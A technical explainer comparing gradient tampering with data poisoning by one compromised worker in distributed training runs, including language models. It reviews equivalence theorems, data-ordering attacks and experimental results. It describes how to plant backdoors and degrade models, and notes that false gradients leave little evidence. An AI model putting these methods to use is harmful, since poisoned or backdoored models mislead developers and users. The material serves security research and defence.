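# Gradient tampering versus data poisoning by one worker in a distributed training run

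## Background: how one worker contributes to a training run

Gradient tampering and data poisoning are two ways one participant can corrupt a neural network that many machines are training together. A participant tampers with gradients by sending the others a result it did not compute as prescribed, and poisons data by running the prescribed computation on corrupted examples. Both attacks exploit the fact that, in modern training, every change to the model is an average of contributions from many machines, and each machine sees very little of what the others did.

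For training purposes, a neural network is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. The training software shows the model some examples (for a language model, stretches of text), calculates the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted them, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. One machine cannot do this at present-day scale. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that a single graphics processor (GPU) would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

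### One training step

The simplest way to split training across workers is data parallelism. Each worker, which may be one machine or a group of them, holds a copy of the model and receives a different part of the training data, called its shard. At every step, a worker takes a batch of examples from its shard and runs the model on them. It then works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the loss on those examples. The workers average their gradients and each applies the same update to its copy of the model, so copies that were identical before the step remain identical after it.

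In a worked example by Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs train a model of about 128 million parameters. At each step, each GPU processes 65,536 tokens (524,288 across all eight) and then contributes a gradient of about 256 megabytes. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it grows with the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates the traffic at roughly 810 gigabytes per worker in each direction at every step, which is too much to inspect by eye.

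Written out, the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/N) Σ g_i

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, and θ(t+1) for their values after the update. N is the number of workers, g_i is the gradient from worker i, and Σ adds up the gradients of all N workers. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how far the parameters move. A gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, so the update subtracts it to lower the loss.

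Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 5.0, and is trained by four workers with a learning rate of 0.1. The workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 1.0, so the parameter moves to 5.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 4.9 on all four machines. The gradients normally differ slightly because each worker computes its own from different examples. Each gradient counts for a quarter of the mean, so changing any one of them by 0.4 would move the mean by 0.1.

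The average also treats individual examples alike. Suppose that every worker processes b examples and that g_i is the mean of the b gradients that those examples produce one by one. Then

(1/N) Σ g_i = (1/(N·b)) × (the sum of the gradients of all N·b examples)

and every example has the weight 1/(N·b), whichever worker processed it. With four workers and eight examples each, that is 1/32. Splitting a batch among machines therefore gives the same result as processing it on one. A small demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) bears this out: the average over four shards matched the gradient from a single device to within about 0.000000015, which is rounding error. It follows that a corrupted document weighs the same in a given step whether it sits in one worker's shard or in another's.

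This depends on how the examples are divided among the workers. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), which describes training an image classifier on 256 GPUs in an hour, warns that implementers often get such details wrong. It recommends shuffling the whole dataset once per pass and dividing that one shuffle among the workers, so that chance decides which worker gets each example. The batches must also be the same size for a plain mean of the workers' gradients to weight every example equally. If one worker averages over 10 examples and another over 30, each example in the small batch gets three times the weight of an example in the large one (1/20 against 1/60). *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet on contributors' machines, corrects for this by weighting each contribution by its number of samples. Even when examples have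 equal weight, one that the model predicts badly tends to pull the average further because it tends to produce a larger gradient.

### Who computes the average

In the simplest arrangement, a central server collects the gradients, averages them and sends out the result. Much of the theory assumes this setup, but large clusters usually have no central server. Instead, the workers compute the average among themselves through collective communication. The standard operation is AllReduce, in which every participant starts with its own vector and finishes with the sum or average of all of them. In one common version, the GPUs form a ring, and each exchanges data only with its two neighbours. The software cuts the gradient into chunks. A running total for each chunk travels round the ring while every GPU adds its own part, and the finished totals then travel round to everyone. Because the GPUs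 mostly exchange running totals, no machine ever has all the separate gradients at once, which is a problem for any defence that compares them.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes such a ring at Meta, built for training on more than 100,000 GPUs. The system's global coordinator detects failed machines, drops the affected group from the run and readmits it after repairs, but does no averaging.

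At this scale, one worker consists of many computers. A plain copy of a model needs room for the parameters, the gradient and the records that the update rule keeps, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a very large model needs more memory than a single device has. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training on about 16,000 GPUs in 128 data-parallel groups, so each worker was a block of about 128 GPUs with a weight of 1/128 in the average, or just under 0.8 per cent. (The workers in that run also divided the storage of the model among themselves and fetched the missing pieces when they needed them, so "each worker holds a copy" is a simplification, but the average is calculated in the same way.) The groups that Si and colleagues describe have about 4,000 GPUs each. With groups of that size, a run on 100,000 GPUs would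 have only about 25 workers, and each would supply 4 per cent of every update.

In an ordinary cluster, one operator owns all the machines and hands out the data. In federated learning, the data stay with the participants, often for privacy, and the operator cannot inspect the shards. These shards also tend to differ from one another because each participant has collected its own, whereas shards dealt from a single shuffle look much alike. In volunteer training, the machines belong to strangers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes training models of up to 4 billion parameters in this kind of setting, with up to 176 workers. Such systems often split the model's layers among machines as well, because few volunteers own hardware that can hold the whole model. The machines then pass intermediate results to one another in addition to gradients.

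Averaging takes longer when the workers are farther apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of a batch that takes four seconds to process and one second to synchronise, so a fifth of the training time is spent on communication. If the workers are in different data centres, synchronising after every batch takes too long to be practical.

The update formula includes no check that g_i is correct. A wrong gradient can arise by accident, because ageing or defective chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without raising an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite reports that such faults disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every week or two, and that Meta counted six in 54 days. They also cite a warning from the Chinese technology company ByteDance that a single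 corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every participating worker. These faults are accidental, but a person who controlled a worker could choose what to send.

### Clipping and the Adam optimiser

Few real runs apply the averaged gradient unchanged. With gradient clipping, if the gradient's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software scales the vector down until its norm equals the threshold, without changing its direction. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed this rule to keep sudden, enormous gradients from disrupting training.

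*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced an optimiser, or update rule, that replaces the plain gradient with a running average of recent gradients and divides each entry by the square root of a running average of that entry's squared gradients. Each parameter then moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step, whether its gradients are large or small.

Clipping and Adam both change how one worker can affect the model. *U-Clip* (2023) describes two ways to clip, either clipping the gradient on each device before combining the results or combining first and clipping the result. Clipping on each device limits how much any one outsized gradient can change the average, while clipping afterwards only shortens the average, whose direction an outsized gradient may already have changed. Adam computes each update from running averages, so a bad gradient still affects updates after the step in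 which it arrived. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the running average of gradients, and about half of that share remains seven steps later.

In their experiments, Altenbernd and colleagues clip the overall norm at 1.0 and use AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. They describe this as common practice, but Adam is no longer universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent Chinese language model, describes using AdamW for a few components and a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of the model.

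### Backdoors, poisoned data and trusted hardware

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. A programming assistant with a backdoor might write sound code unless a request contains the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, since testers do not know the trigger. An availability attack is much cruder. It aims to make the whole model useless, and the operator will usually notice.

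Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. The poisoner doesn't need to touch the training software or know which machines will run it. Language models learn from web crawls, books and code repositories, as Avesani and colleagues recount, and some of that material comes from places where almost anyone can publish. Poison can therefore enter long before the operator divides the data into shards, but it can also enter at a single worker. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines that case as a worker that follows its instructions correctly on a dataset that an adversary has corrupted. Experiments have found that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor.

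A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the memory inside it, so even the operating system and the cloud provider's management software cannot read it. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions, according to Bicakci (2026) in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. GPUs have TEEs too, and *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines the overhead of running data-parallel training inside them.

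Attestation lets someone check remotely which software a TEE has started. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code or its configuration changes, then puts it in a report and signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with an approved one. The report must also contain a fresh number from the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Bicakci, who wants to use attestation for AI systems that help judge grant applications, notes that it can show that the approved model processed the unmodified application, but not that the verdict was good. Attestation has a similar limit in a training run, since approved software can run correctly on bad examples.

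A worker may be malicious because an intruder has taken it over or because its owner is dishonest. It could then send a made-up gradient or compute a correct gradient on a poisoned data shard. The open questions are which of these the worker can actually do and which the other parties can detect.

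## What separates a false gradient from an honest gradient on poisoned data

G(θ, B) is the mean gradient of a batch B of examples at the current parameters θ. An honest worker sends G(θ, B) for a batch of genuine examples from its shard. A worker that tampers with its gradient can instead send any vector of d real numbers, where d is the number of parameters in the model. A worker with a poisoned shard calculates its gradient exactly as prescribed and sends G(θ, B′), but the batch B′ contains corrupted examples.

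The poisoner can therefore send only vectors that some batch of permitted examples produces. If F is the set of examples that the training software accepts (images of the right size, say, or text made of known tokens), the poisoner chooses from

P(θ) = { G(θ, B′) : every example in B′ belongs to F }

and P(θ) is a subset of R^d. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, draw this as nested regions, with the gradients of permitted data inside the gradients of any data at all, and those inside R^d. Farhadkhani and colleagues state the same relation in terms of attackers. A Byzantine worker may deviate from its instructions in any way, so it can do everything that a worker with poisoned data can do.

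In the earlier example, the model has one parameter at 5.0, and four workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The last worker can reverse the step by sending −7 instead of 1.0, which lowers the mean from 1.0 to −1.0 and moves the parameter up to 5.1 instead of down to 4.9.

Whether poisoned data could do the same depends on the examples. Suppose the model estimates an average rating, each example is a rating x between 0 and 10, and the loss is ½(θ − x)², which has the gradient θ − x. The honest gradients correspond to batches with average ratings of 4.0, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.0. A gradient of −7 would require an average rating of 12, which is above the maximum. The strongest push a poisoner can give in that direction comes from filling its batch with tens. That gives a gradient of −5, a mean of −0.5 and a new parameter of 5.05, so the poisoner still reverses the step but moves the parameter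 only half as far as the gradient of −7 would. If nobody enforced the scale, a batch of twelves would give exactly −7.

The restriction to honest gradients limits how far a poisoner can push a model with a single parameter, and with many parameters it also limits the direction. The small colour images in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues have 3,072 numbers each, far fewer than the parameters of most neural networks, so one image cannot steer every parameter separately. Text is discrete, so a batch of fixed length has a finite (though enormous) number of possible contents and can produce only finitely many gradients.

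P(θ) changes whenever θ does, and nobody has a usable description of it for a deep network, so an operator can't look up whether real data could have produced a given vector. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the server ignores implausible vectors, but it studies a simpler case in which each user reports the pull of its own model on a shared one. Under some of its training objectives, the plausible vectors are those up to a fixed length, and under another, every vector is plausible.

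A vector inside P(θ) can also be false, because the definition depends on how the worker obtained it. A worker that skips its batch and resends an old gradient has tampered, even if some batch would have given the same numbers.

Much of the literature calls gradient tampering "model poisoning", including the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls it "model update poisoning" and argues that, because data poisoning is a subset of it, an effective defence against attackers who know the model and can alter its updates must also work against data poisoning. This is true of defences that limit what a vector can do regardless of its origin, but not of defences that check whether the worker carried out the prescribed computation, because a worker that poisons its data still carries it out.

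### Assigned and contributed shards

How a worker comes to hold poisoned examples depends on who supplies its shard. The developer supplies an assigned shard, while the worker supplies a contributed one. With assigned shards, the developer's data loader, the software that reads training data and feeds it to the model, determines which examples each worker processes.

Published recipes for large models generally use assigned shards. NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale*, a guide to the company's Megatron training software, describes a common method in which every worker derives the same shuffled order from a shared random seed and takes its own subset of the samples, without overlap or communication between workers. *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader*, part of the Allen Institute for AI's open training library OLMo-core, uses a similar method. It shuffles the whole dataset, cuts it into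 batches and distributes the examples in each batch to the workers in turn, so with four workers each gets every fourth example.

Other developers differ mainly in where they assign data to workers. The loader in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reads sequences that the developers prepared in advance and partitions them among the machines, and *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a separate shard for each data-parallel worker. In *MegaScale-Data* (2025), a central planner draws up the loading plans and separate processes carry them out. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) studies training across distant sites that run when renewable electricity would otherwise go to waste. A coordinator assigns shards to each site and specifies where to resume in each shard.

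In federated learning, participants typically contribute their own data shards, and *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a malicious participant can alter its private shard at will. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary distributed training, where the whole dataset is visible within the network and defects are at least easy to detect.

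A worker may still be able to replace the data in its assigned shard. In *Zephon*, Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) run their data loader on the training machine. They call this the standard industry arrangement, judging by the customers of DatologyAI, where most of them work. In *DistFlow* (2025), each worker's loader identifies its shard and reads only that one. The developer chooses the examples, but the worker's machine fetches them, so whoever controls that machine could feed the model something else.

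This is a practical problem when strangers own the machines. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model on the machines of unvetted participants. The system assigns data to each participant, and a validator tests whether the participant used it. The validator measures how much the participant's update lowers the loss on the assigned data and on other data, and gives the participant a negative score if the loss falls more on the other data. The system relies on a procedure from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which keeps a running average of these comparisons. The comparisons are meant to catch participants that ignore their assigned data, which is much easier than finding a few corrupted documents within it.

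### Is data the easier route?

Gradient tampering and data poisoning differ at least in the attacker's freedom and ability to adapt, the access they require and the evidence they leave. Because of these differences, the common view among researchers that data poisoning is the more realistic threat is too broad. Farhadkhani and colleagues reported this view in 2022, along with the objection that arbitrary gradients are an unlikely danger where trusted organisations own the workers. Bouaziz and colleagues likewise write that gradient attacks threaten far fewer systems.

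**Freedom.** Poisoning data is harder than tampering with gradients in this respect, because the poisoner has fewer vectors to choose from. When Bouaziz and colleagues tightened the rules on which images an attacker could use, the attack grew weaker. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to ruin the model would want to send −7. Someone planting a backdoor needs only examples that teach the model the hidden behaviour, and the gradients of those examples lie within P(θ) by definition.

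A tamperer can adapt each gradient to how training is going, because a worker has the current parameters at every step. A poisoner usually prepares the poison once, before training, and may never see the model. If the loader shuffles the data, the poisoner also cannot choose when the model trains on the poison, whereas *FLTracer* (2023), a study of how to trace attacks in federated learning, lists control over timing among an adversary's capabilities. However, a poisoned document takes effect whenever the loader reaches it, even if the poisoner lost all access months earlier, while a tamperer can send no more gradients after losing control of the worker.

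Access is the strongest reason for an attacker to choose data poisoning over gradient tampering, at least for contributed shards. To send a false gradient, an attacker must control the code running on a worker or the network traffic leaving it. Poisoning data only requires a way to write to the data. A participant that contributes its own shard already has this, and someone whose web page ends up in a crawl needs no access to the training system.

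When a worker is assigned its shard, the advantage mostly disappears. The attacker could alter the developer's stored copy, but the poisoned examples may then go to any worker, so controlling one particular worker doesn't help. The attacker could also replace examples as they enter that worker's memory, but this usually requires control of the machine, which would also let the attacker send a false gradient. Poisoning an assigned shard therefore takes about the same access as tampering and gives the attacker less freedom.

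Different people may control different parts of a system. A storage administrator, for example, might be able to change what a worker reads but not what it computes. NIST lists control of the training data, the model and the source code as separate attacker capabilities. It classifies malicious updates in federated learning as control of the model and has no separate entry for altering gradients in transit.

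How realistic tampering seems also depends on the share of workers an attacker needs. Leading attacks on federated learning assume that the adversary has compromised up to 25 per cent of the participants, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). That would be hard with thousands of participants, but a large cluster may have only about 25 workers. Bouaziz and colleagues cite earlier theory that one malicious worker can make a model useless under plain averaging.

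In one publicised case, an insider reportedly sabotaged training through code. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. Wu (2024), on the news site TechNode, relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern had exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to inject destructive code into shared models. According to that report, the team could not find the cause of the problem. The company called online claims about the damage exaggerated, and Fortune (2024) attributes the technical details to social media posts. One case cannot show which method is more common, but it suggests that an insider who can change code may have little reason to poison data.

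A false gradient leaves very little evidence, because ring all-reduce never gathers the separate gradients in one place and a large model's gradients are too big to store at every step. Poisoned examples may remain in the dataset, where an investigator could find them long afterwards. In this respect, poisoning data looks riskier for an attacker than sending a false gradient.

However, finding the examples does not prove wrongdoing. Farhadkhani and colleagues observed in 2022 that a poisoner can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it performed the computation correctly. In areas without clear right answers, such as content moderation, it can also insist that the data reflect its honest opinion. The researchers consider gradient attacks more likely to arouse suspicion because the attacker adapts them during training.

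A worker with an assigned shard does not have this excuse, since the developer has the original examples to compare against. Some of the records needed for this comparison already exist because they help make runs repeatable. OLMo-core saves a fingerprint of the dataset with each checkpoint (a saved state of the training run) and by default will not resume if the fingerprint no longer matches. Böther and colleagues used hashes to confirm that runs on different numbers of GPUs received identical batches. Such records could help expose a swapped example only if the suspected worker does not control them.

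### Hard cases

Changing labels is fairly clearly data poisoning. In supervised learning, each example consists of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". An attacker who changes only the label still corrupts the example, and NIST treats "label flipping" as data poisoning. Some poisoners cannot change the labels, perhaps because someone else assigns them, so they have a smaller set of possible examples to choose from. In ordinary language-model training, the model learns to predict each next token, so the text supplies both the inputs and the labels, and changing a document changes both.

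A worker that changes the loss function is tampering with the gradient, even if every example is genuine and nobody edits the resulting vector by hand. In the rating model, a worker whose ratings average 4.0 should send 1.0, but if it multiplies the loss by −7, it sends −7 from the same ratings. *FLTracer* lists changes to the loss, and to training settings such as the local learning rate, separately from changes to the update. These distinctions help describe what the attacker did, but in each case the worker did not follow the prescribed computation.

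Repeated examples can be either data poisoning or gradient tampering. With four workers and eight examples each, a worker that fills its batch with copies of one genuine document raises that document's weight in the update from 1/32 to 8/32. If the copies are in the shard and the worker processes them as it finds them, this is data poisoning, even though every copy is genuine, because someone has corrupted the shard's composition. If the shard is intact but the worker repeatedly uses one document when the shared seed prescribes others, the worker has tampered with the gradient.

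The order of the examples raises a similar difficulty. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a model or plant a backdoor in it using only genuine, unaltered examples, by choosing their order. Training normally assumes that examples arrive in random order, but developers rarely test or enforce this. To a first approximation, one pass over the data changes the parameters by the same amount in any order. However, a smaller correction, proportional to the square of the learning rate, does depend on the order, and an attacker can exploit it.

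On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a model trained without an attack reached about 90.5 per cent accuracy. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced this to between 78 and 80 per cent. When the attacker regrouped individual images into different batches, the best accuracy was between 26 and 31 per cent, reached during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was only observing. On a set of news articles, however, reordering whole batches made almost no difference.

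To plant the backdoor, the attacker picked genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. The planted behaviour appeared on about 91 per cent of triggered inputs when the attacker could see the model and 68 per cent when it could not, though results varied widely between runs. Ordinary poisoned data reached 99 per cent. The models were small, and the attacker controlled the order of the data for the entire training run. One worker among many would control only its own part of each batch, and Shumailov and colleagues did not measure what such a worker could achieve.

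When a worker attacks by changing only the order of the data, every gradient is the correct gradient of a genuine batch, so inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing wrong. Whether the worker has tampered depends on its instructions. If the data loader derives the order from a shared seed, the choice of batch is part of the prescribed computation, and a worker that uses another order has violated its instructions. In a federated system that lets participants choose their own batches, it may not have violated any. The attack then fits neither definition, but the developer could close this gap by prescribing the order.

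Poison that the attacker rewrites at every step is data poisoning by definition, but it has little in common with a bad document in a web crawl. Bouaziz and colleagues gave their attacker the current parameters and let it make new poisoned images for each update. They did this because earlier comparisons had usually compared gradients revised at every step with data prepared only once, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from adaptation. When both attackers could adapt, poisoning the data was still less effective overall than sending the malicious gradient directly, at least on the small image classifiers they tested. A poisoner that adapts this way needs nearly the same access as a tamperer and may leave no poisoned file behind. Of the four differences, only the narrower choice of vectors follows from the definitions, and most of the others may not apply to an attacker who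 can rewrite its data at every step.

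## Whether poisoned data can reproduce a false gradient

A poisoner cannot copy every false gradient, because real examples can produce only some of the vectors that a worker could send. But they may not need to, since an attacker usually cares about the finished model, and different series of gradients can lead to the same one. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for certain simple models, poisoned data can bring training to any end point that false gradients can reach, provided the false gradients converge. The proof does not cover neural networks, for which the most direct evidence comes from experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues. Their poisoned images sometimes did as much damage as false gradients, but far less reliably.

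### The equivalence theorem

The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which every user has a model of its own and all users help to train a shared one. Recommendation and text autocompletion are typical uses. User n has a dataset D_n and a personal model θ_n, and the shared model is ρ. Training looks for the models that minimise

Loss = Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

where both sums run over all users. L_n measures how badly user n's model fits that user's data. R is a penalty that grows with the distance between the personal model and the shared one, so each personal model is a compromise between its owner's data and everyone else's.

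At each step, the server sends out the shared model ρ, and every user updates its personal model. The user then reports the gradient of R with respect to ρ, which gives how strongly and in which direction the personal model pulls on the shared one. The server adds up the reports, multiplies the sum by the learning rate and subtracts the result from ρ. Users therefore never send the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples, which is what workers send in an ordinary run.

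The earlier rating example fits this scheme. Let the penalty be ½(ρ − θ_n)², so that each user reports ρ − θ_n, and suppose each user has enough ratings that their personal model settles very close to their average rating. Three honest users have averages of 4.0, 3.8 and 4.2, and a fourth user wants the shared model to settle at 5.0. At that value the honest reports are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which sum to 3.0, so the fourth user can hold the model there by reporting −3.0. They can also submit a large number of ratings that average 8.0 and follow their instructions exactly, because 5.0 − 8.0 is also −3.0.

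The two attacks lead to the same final model but take different steps to reach it. If the shared model starts at 4.0 and the learning rate is 0.1, a constant false report of −3.0 moves it to 4.3 in the first step, while the poisoned ratings move it to 4.4. The theorem likewise applies only to where training finishes, not to individual updates.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that every user's loss is convex. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex loss never passes below the graph, so training cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. The theorem also assumes that the learning rate is constant and that the false gradients settle towards a fixed vector, as the constant −3.0 trivially does. It does not cover an attack whose gradients never stop changing direction.

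The remaining assumption is that the system can recover an honest user's preferred model if the user supplies enough data that agree with it, apart from some noise. More precisely, for any margin of error ε and any probability of failure δ, there must be some number of examples, which may depend on what the other users supply, beyond which the learned personal model lies within ε of the preferred one with probability at least 1 − δ. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning, after the standard term "probably approximately correct", and prove that linear regression and logistic regression (a simple classifier) both have it.

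Under these assumptions, the theorem states that for any target model, a converging series of false gradients can drive the shared model to the target if and only if, for every ε > 0, some dataset brings the trained shared model within ε of that target. So if no converging series of false gradients can reach a target, poisoned data cannot get arbitrarily close to it either.

### How the proof works

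The proof connects the two attacks through an intermediate one, called a model attack. The attacker picks a personal model, never updates it, and truthfully reports that model's pull on the shared model at every step. In the rating example, the attacker would fix the personal model at 8.0.

The first step is to replace the false gradients with a model attack. The false gradients converge to some final vector. The server ignores any vector that no personal model could produce, so some personal model must produce that final vector, or one as close to it as the attacker likes. If the attacker fixes that model from the start, all the users' gradients sum to zero at almost the same point as before. Convexity guarantees that there is only one such point, so training converges to it.

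To replace the model attack with data, the attacker labels many examples the way an honest user who preferred the chosen model would. The recovery assumption, which is meant to serve honest users, guarantees that the system will learn what a user wants if they provide enough data. The system therefore learns a personal model very close to the chosen one. Because the penalty changes smoothly, the shared model also ends up very close to where the model attack would have put it.

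It is easier to show that false gradients can reproduce the effect of poisoned data. Poisoned data lead to some personal model, which the attacker could have reported directly, and reporting a fixed model is one way of sending false gradients.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also used the equivalence to show that known limits on defences against false gradients apply to poisoned data. They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a simple linear classifier. Ten honest users held 60,000 images between them. With 2,000 poisoned images, one attacker made the shared model label zeros as ones, ones as twos and so on. These images contained pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack that stayed within the range needed significantly more images.

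### How much data the poisoner needs

The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists but puts no limit on its size. This omission matters little in the personalised system, because L_n sums the losses over a user's examples, so a user who contributes more data gains more influence. The researchers defend summing on the grounds that averaging would give a user with ten examples as much weight as one with 60,000. In their test on clothing images with many wrong labels, the shared model's accuracy was below 60 per cent with averaging and about 80 per cent with summing.

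In a data-parallel run with N workers and batches of equal size, each worker's gradient counts for 1/N of the average. A worker can't increase that share by putting more poisoned documents in its shard, so the question is whether any dataset would be enough to reproduce a false gradient at a fixed share of the batch.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, answer it for some simple models. They consider one model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, with a proportion p of poison. Training can come to rest at the parameters w only if the clean and the poisoned gradients cancel there:

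(1 − p) · g_clean(w) + p · g_poison(w) = 0

In linear regression with no limits on the inputs, examples can produce any gradient, so some dataset satisfies the equation however small p is. Logistic regression limits the gradients that examples can produce: the product w · g_poison (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) never falls below about −0.28. The poisoner needs examples that counteract the clean data and keep the model at w, but a model at w already classifies such examples correctly, so each has little effect on it.

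The ratio of poisoned to clean data must therefore be at least w · g_clean / 0.28. If w · g_clean is 0.07, for example, the poisoner must supply at least about a quarter as much data as everyone else combined, and no smaller dataset can produce the target. A worker that supplies 1/128 of every batch could reach only targets for which w · g_clean is below roughly 0.002.

Logistic regression also satisfies the recovery assumption of the equivalence theorem. The two results are compatible because the theorem does not limit how much data the poisoner can use, while Lu and colleagues fix the poisoner's share. A fixed share is more realistic for a single worker. However, their threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, and many other sets would serve an attacker who only wants a bad model.

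For neural networks, Lu and colleagues compared data poisoning with editing the parameters directly. In their earlier work, adding 3 per cent poisoned data had lowered a small network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 percentage points. Editing the parameters lowered it by 24.78 points, with a smaller overall change. On CIFAR-10, the same proportion of poisoned data had lowered a larger network's accuracy by 5.54 points. Poisoning of this kind had reduced accuracy only modestly, and nobody had yet used it to make a neural network useless.

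### Why the theorem does not cover a language model

Most of the theorem's assumptions fail for a language model. The model's loss is not convex, and its learning rate normally rises at the start of training and falls later. The theorem also compares models that have finished minimising the loss, whereas developers tend to stop training after a planned amount of text.

The recovery assumption fails for a more basic reason, which is that many different lists of parameters describe the same network. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that two neurons can swap places, together with their connections, without changing what the network does. No amount of data could therefore identify one list as the user's preferred model. One could redefine the preference as one for certain behaviour, as the researchers note, but the proof depends on distances between parameters.

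The personalised setting is less of an obstacle. As the penalty for distance from the shared model grows, the personal models converge to it and the system approaches ordinary federated learning.

The researchers suggest a partial workaround. If all the layers of a network except the last are already trained and frozen, training the last layer amounts to linear regression or classification, and the theory essentially applies. They ran a successful false-gradient attack in this setting on a network for CIFAR-10. Reproducing the attack with poisoned data would require inputs that the frozen layers convert into particular vectors, which is possible only in some applications. The workaround does not apply to pre-training a language model, which changes every layer.

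*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) restates a theorem by Hardt and colleagues about groups of people who coordinate the data they contribute. Such a group can steer a model to a target if, at every point on the straight line from the starting parameters to the target, it can supply data whose gradient pushes the model toward the target. This theorem also assumes that such data exists, which is in doubt for a neural network.

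When these assumptions fail, poisoned data might still match false gradients on a neural network, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Experiments on neural networks

In the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, the tamperer and the poisoner had equal opportunities to adapt, as described earlier, and both knew the update rule. Neither could see the honest examples in the current batch, but each had a separate sample of similar images. The attacker contributed between 1 and 48 per cent of each batch. Only the lower end of this range is relevant to a single corrupt worker in a large run.

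The main model was a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, with 1.6 million parameters. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and ran each setting four times. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. They took three kinds of false gradient from earlier research, two of them blunt and one subtle enough to pass for an honest worker's gradient. To reproduce these with poisoned data, they searched at each step for images whose correctly computed gradient would approximate the false one.

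With plain averaging, all three kinds of false gradient reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, even when they made up only 1 per cent of the contributions. This happened with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the averaged gradient directly, and Adam.

The poisoned images were much less consistent. With plain SGD and 1 per cent poison, images that imitated the subtle gradient made training diverge in three of the four runs, meaning the model kept getting worse instead of settling. All of these images were valid, with ordinary pixel values and a permitted label. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, this was the first time anyone had used data poisoning to reduce a neural network's performance to chance. But four runs are few, and images that imitated either of the blunt gradients at most slowed training slightly.

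With Adam, none of the poisoned images made the convolutional network useless. The table gives the model's best accuracy on held-out images during training, as a range across the three kinds of attack.

| Corrupted share of each batch | False gradients: best accuracy (%) | Poisoned images: best accuracy (%) | Poisoned images: epoch of best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 9.9–10.2 | 66.3–66.4 | 5–6 |
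| 5% | 9.8–10.3 | 65.3–66.5 | 7 |
| 10% | 10.0–10.1 | 63.6–65.7 | 10–19 |
| 20% | 10.0–10.2 | 61.2–62.5 | 17–34 |

At 1 per cent, the poison lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 20 per cent, it lowered accuracy by about five or six points, and the model took four to nine times as long to reach its best result. Such a delay would be expensive for a large model, and the researchers count it as an attack in its own right.

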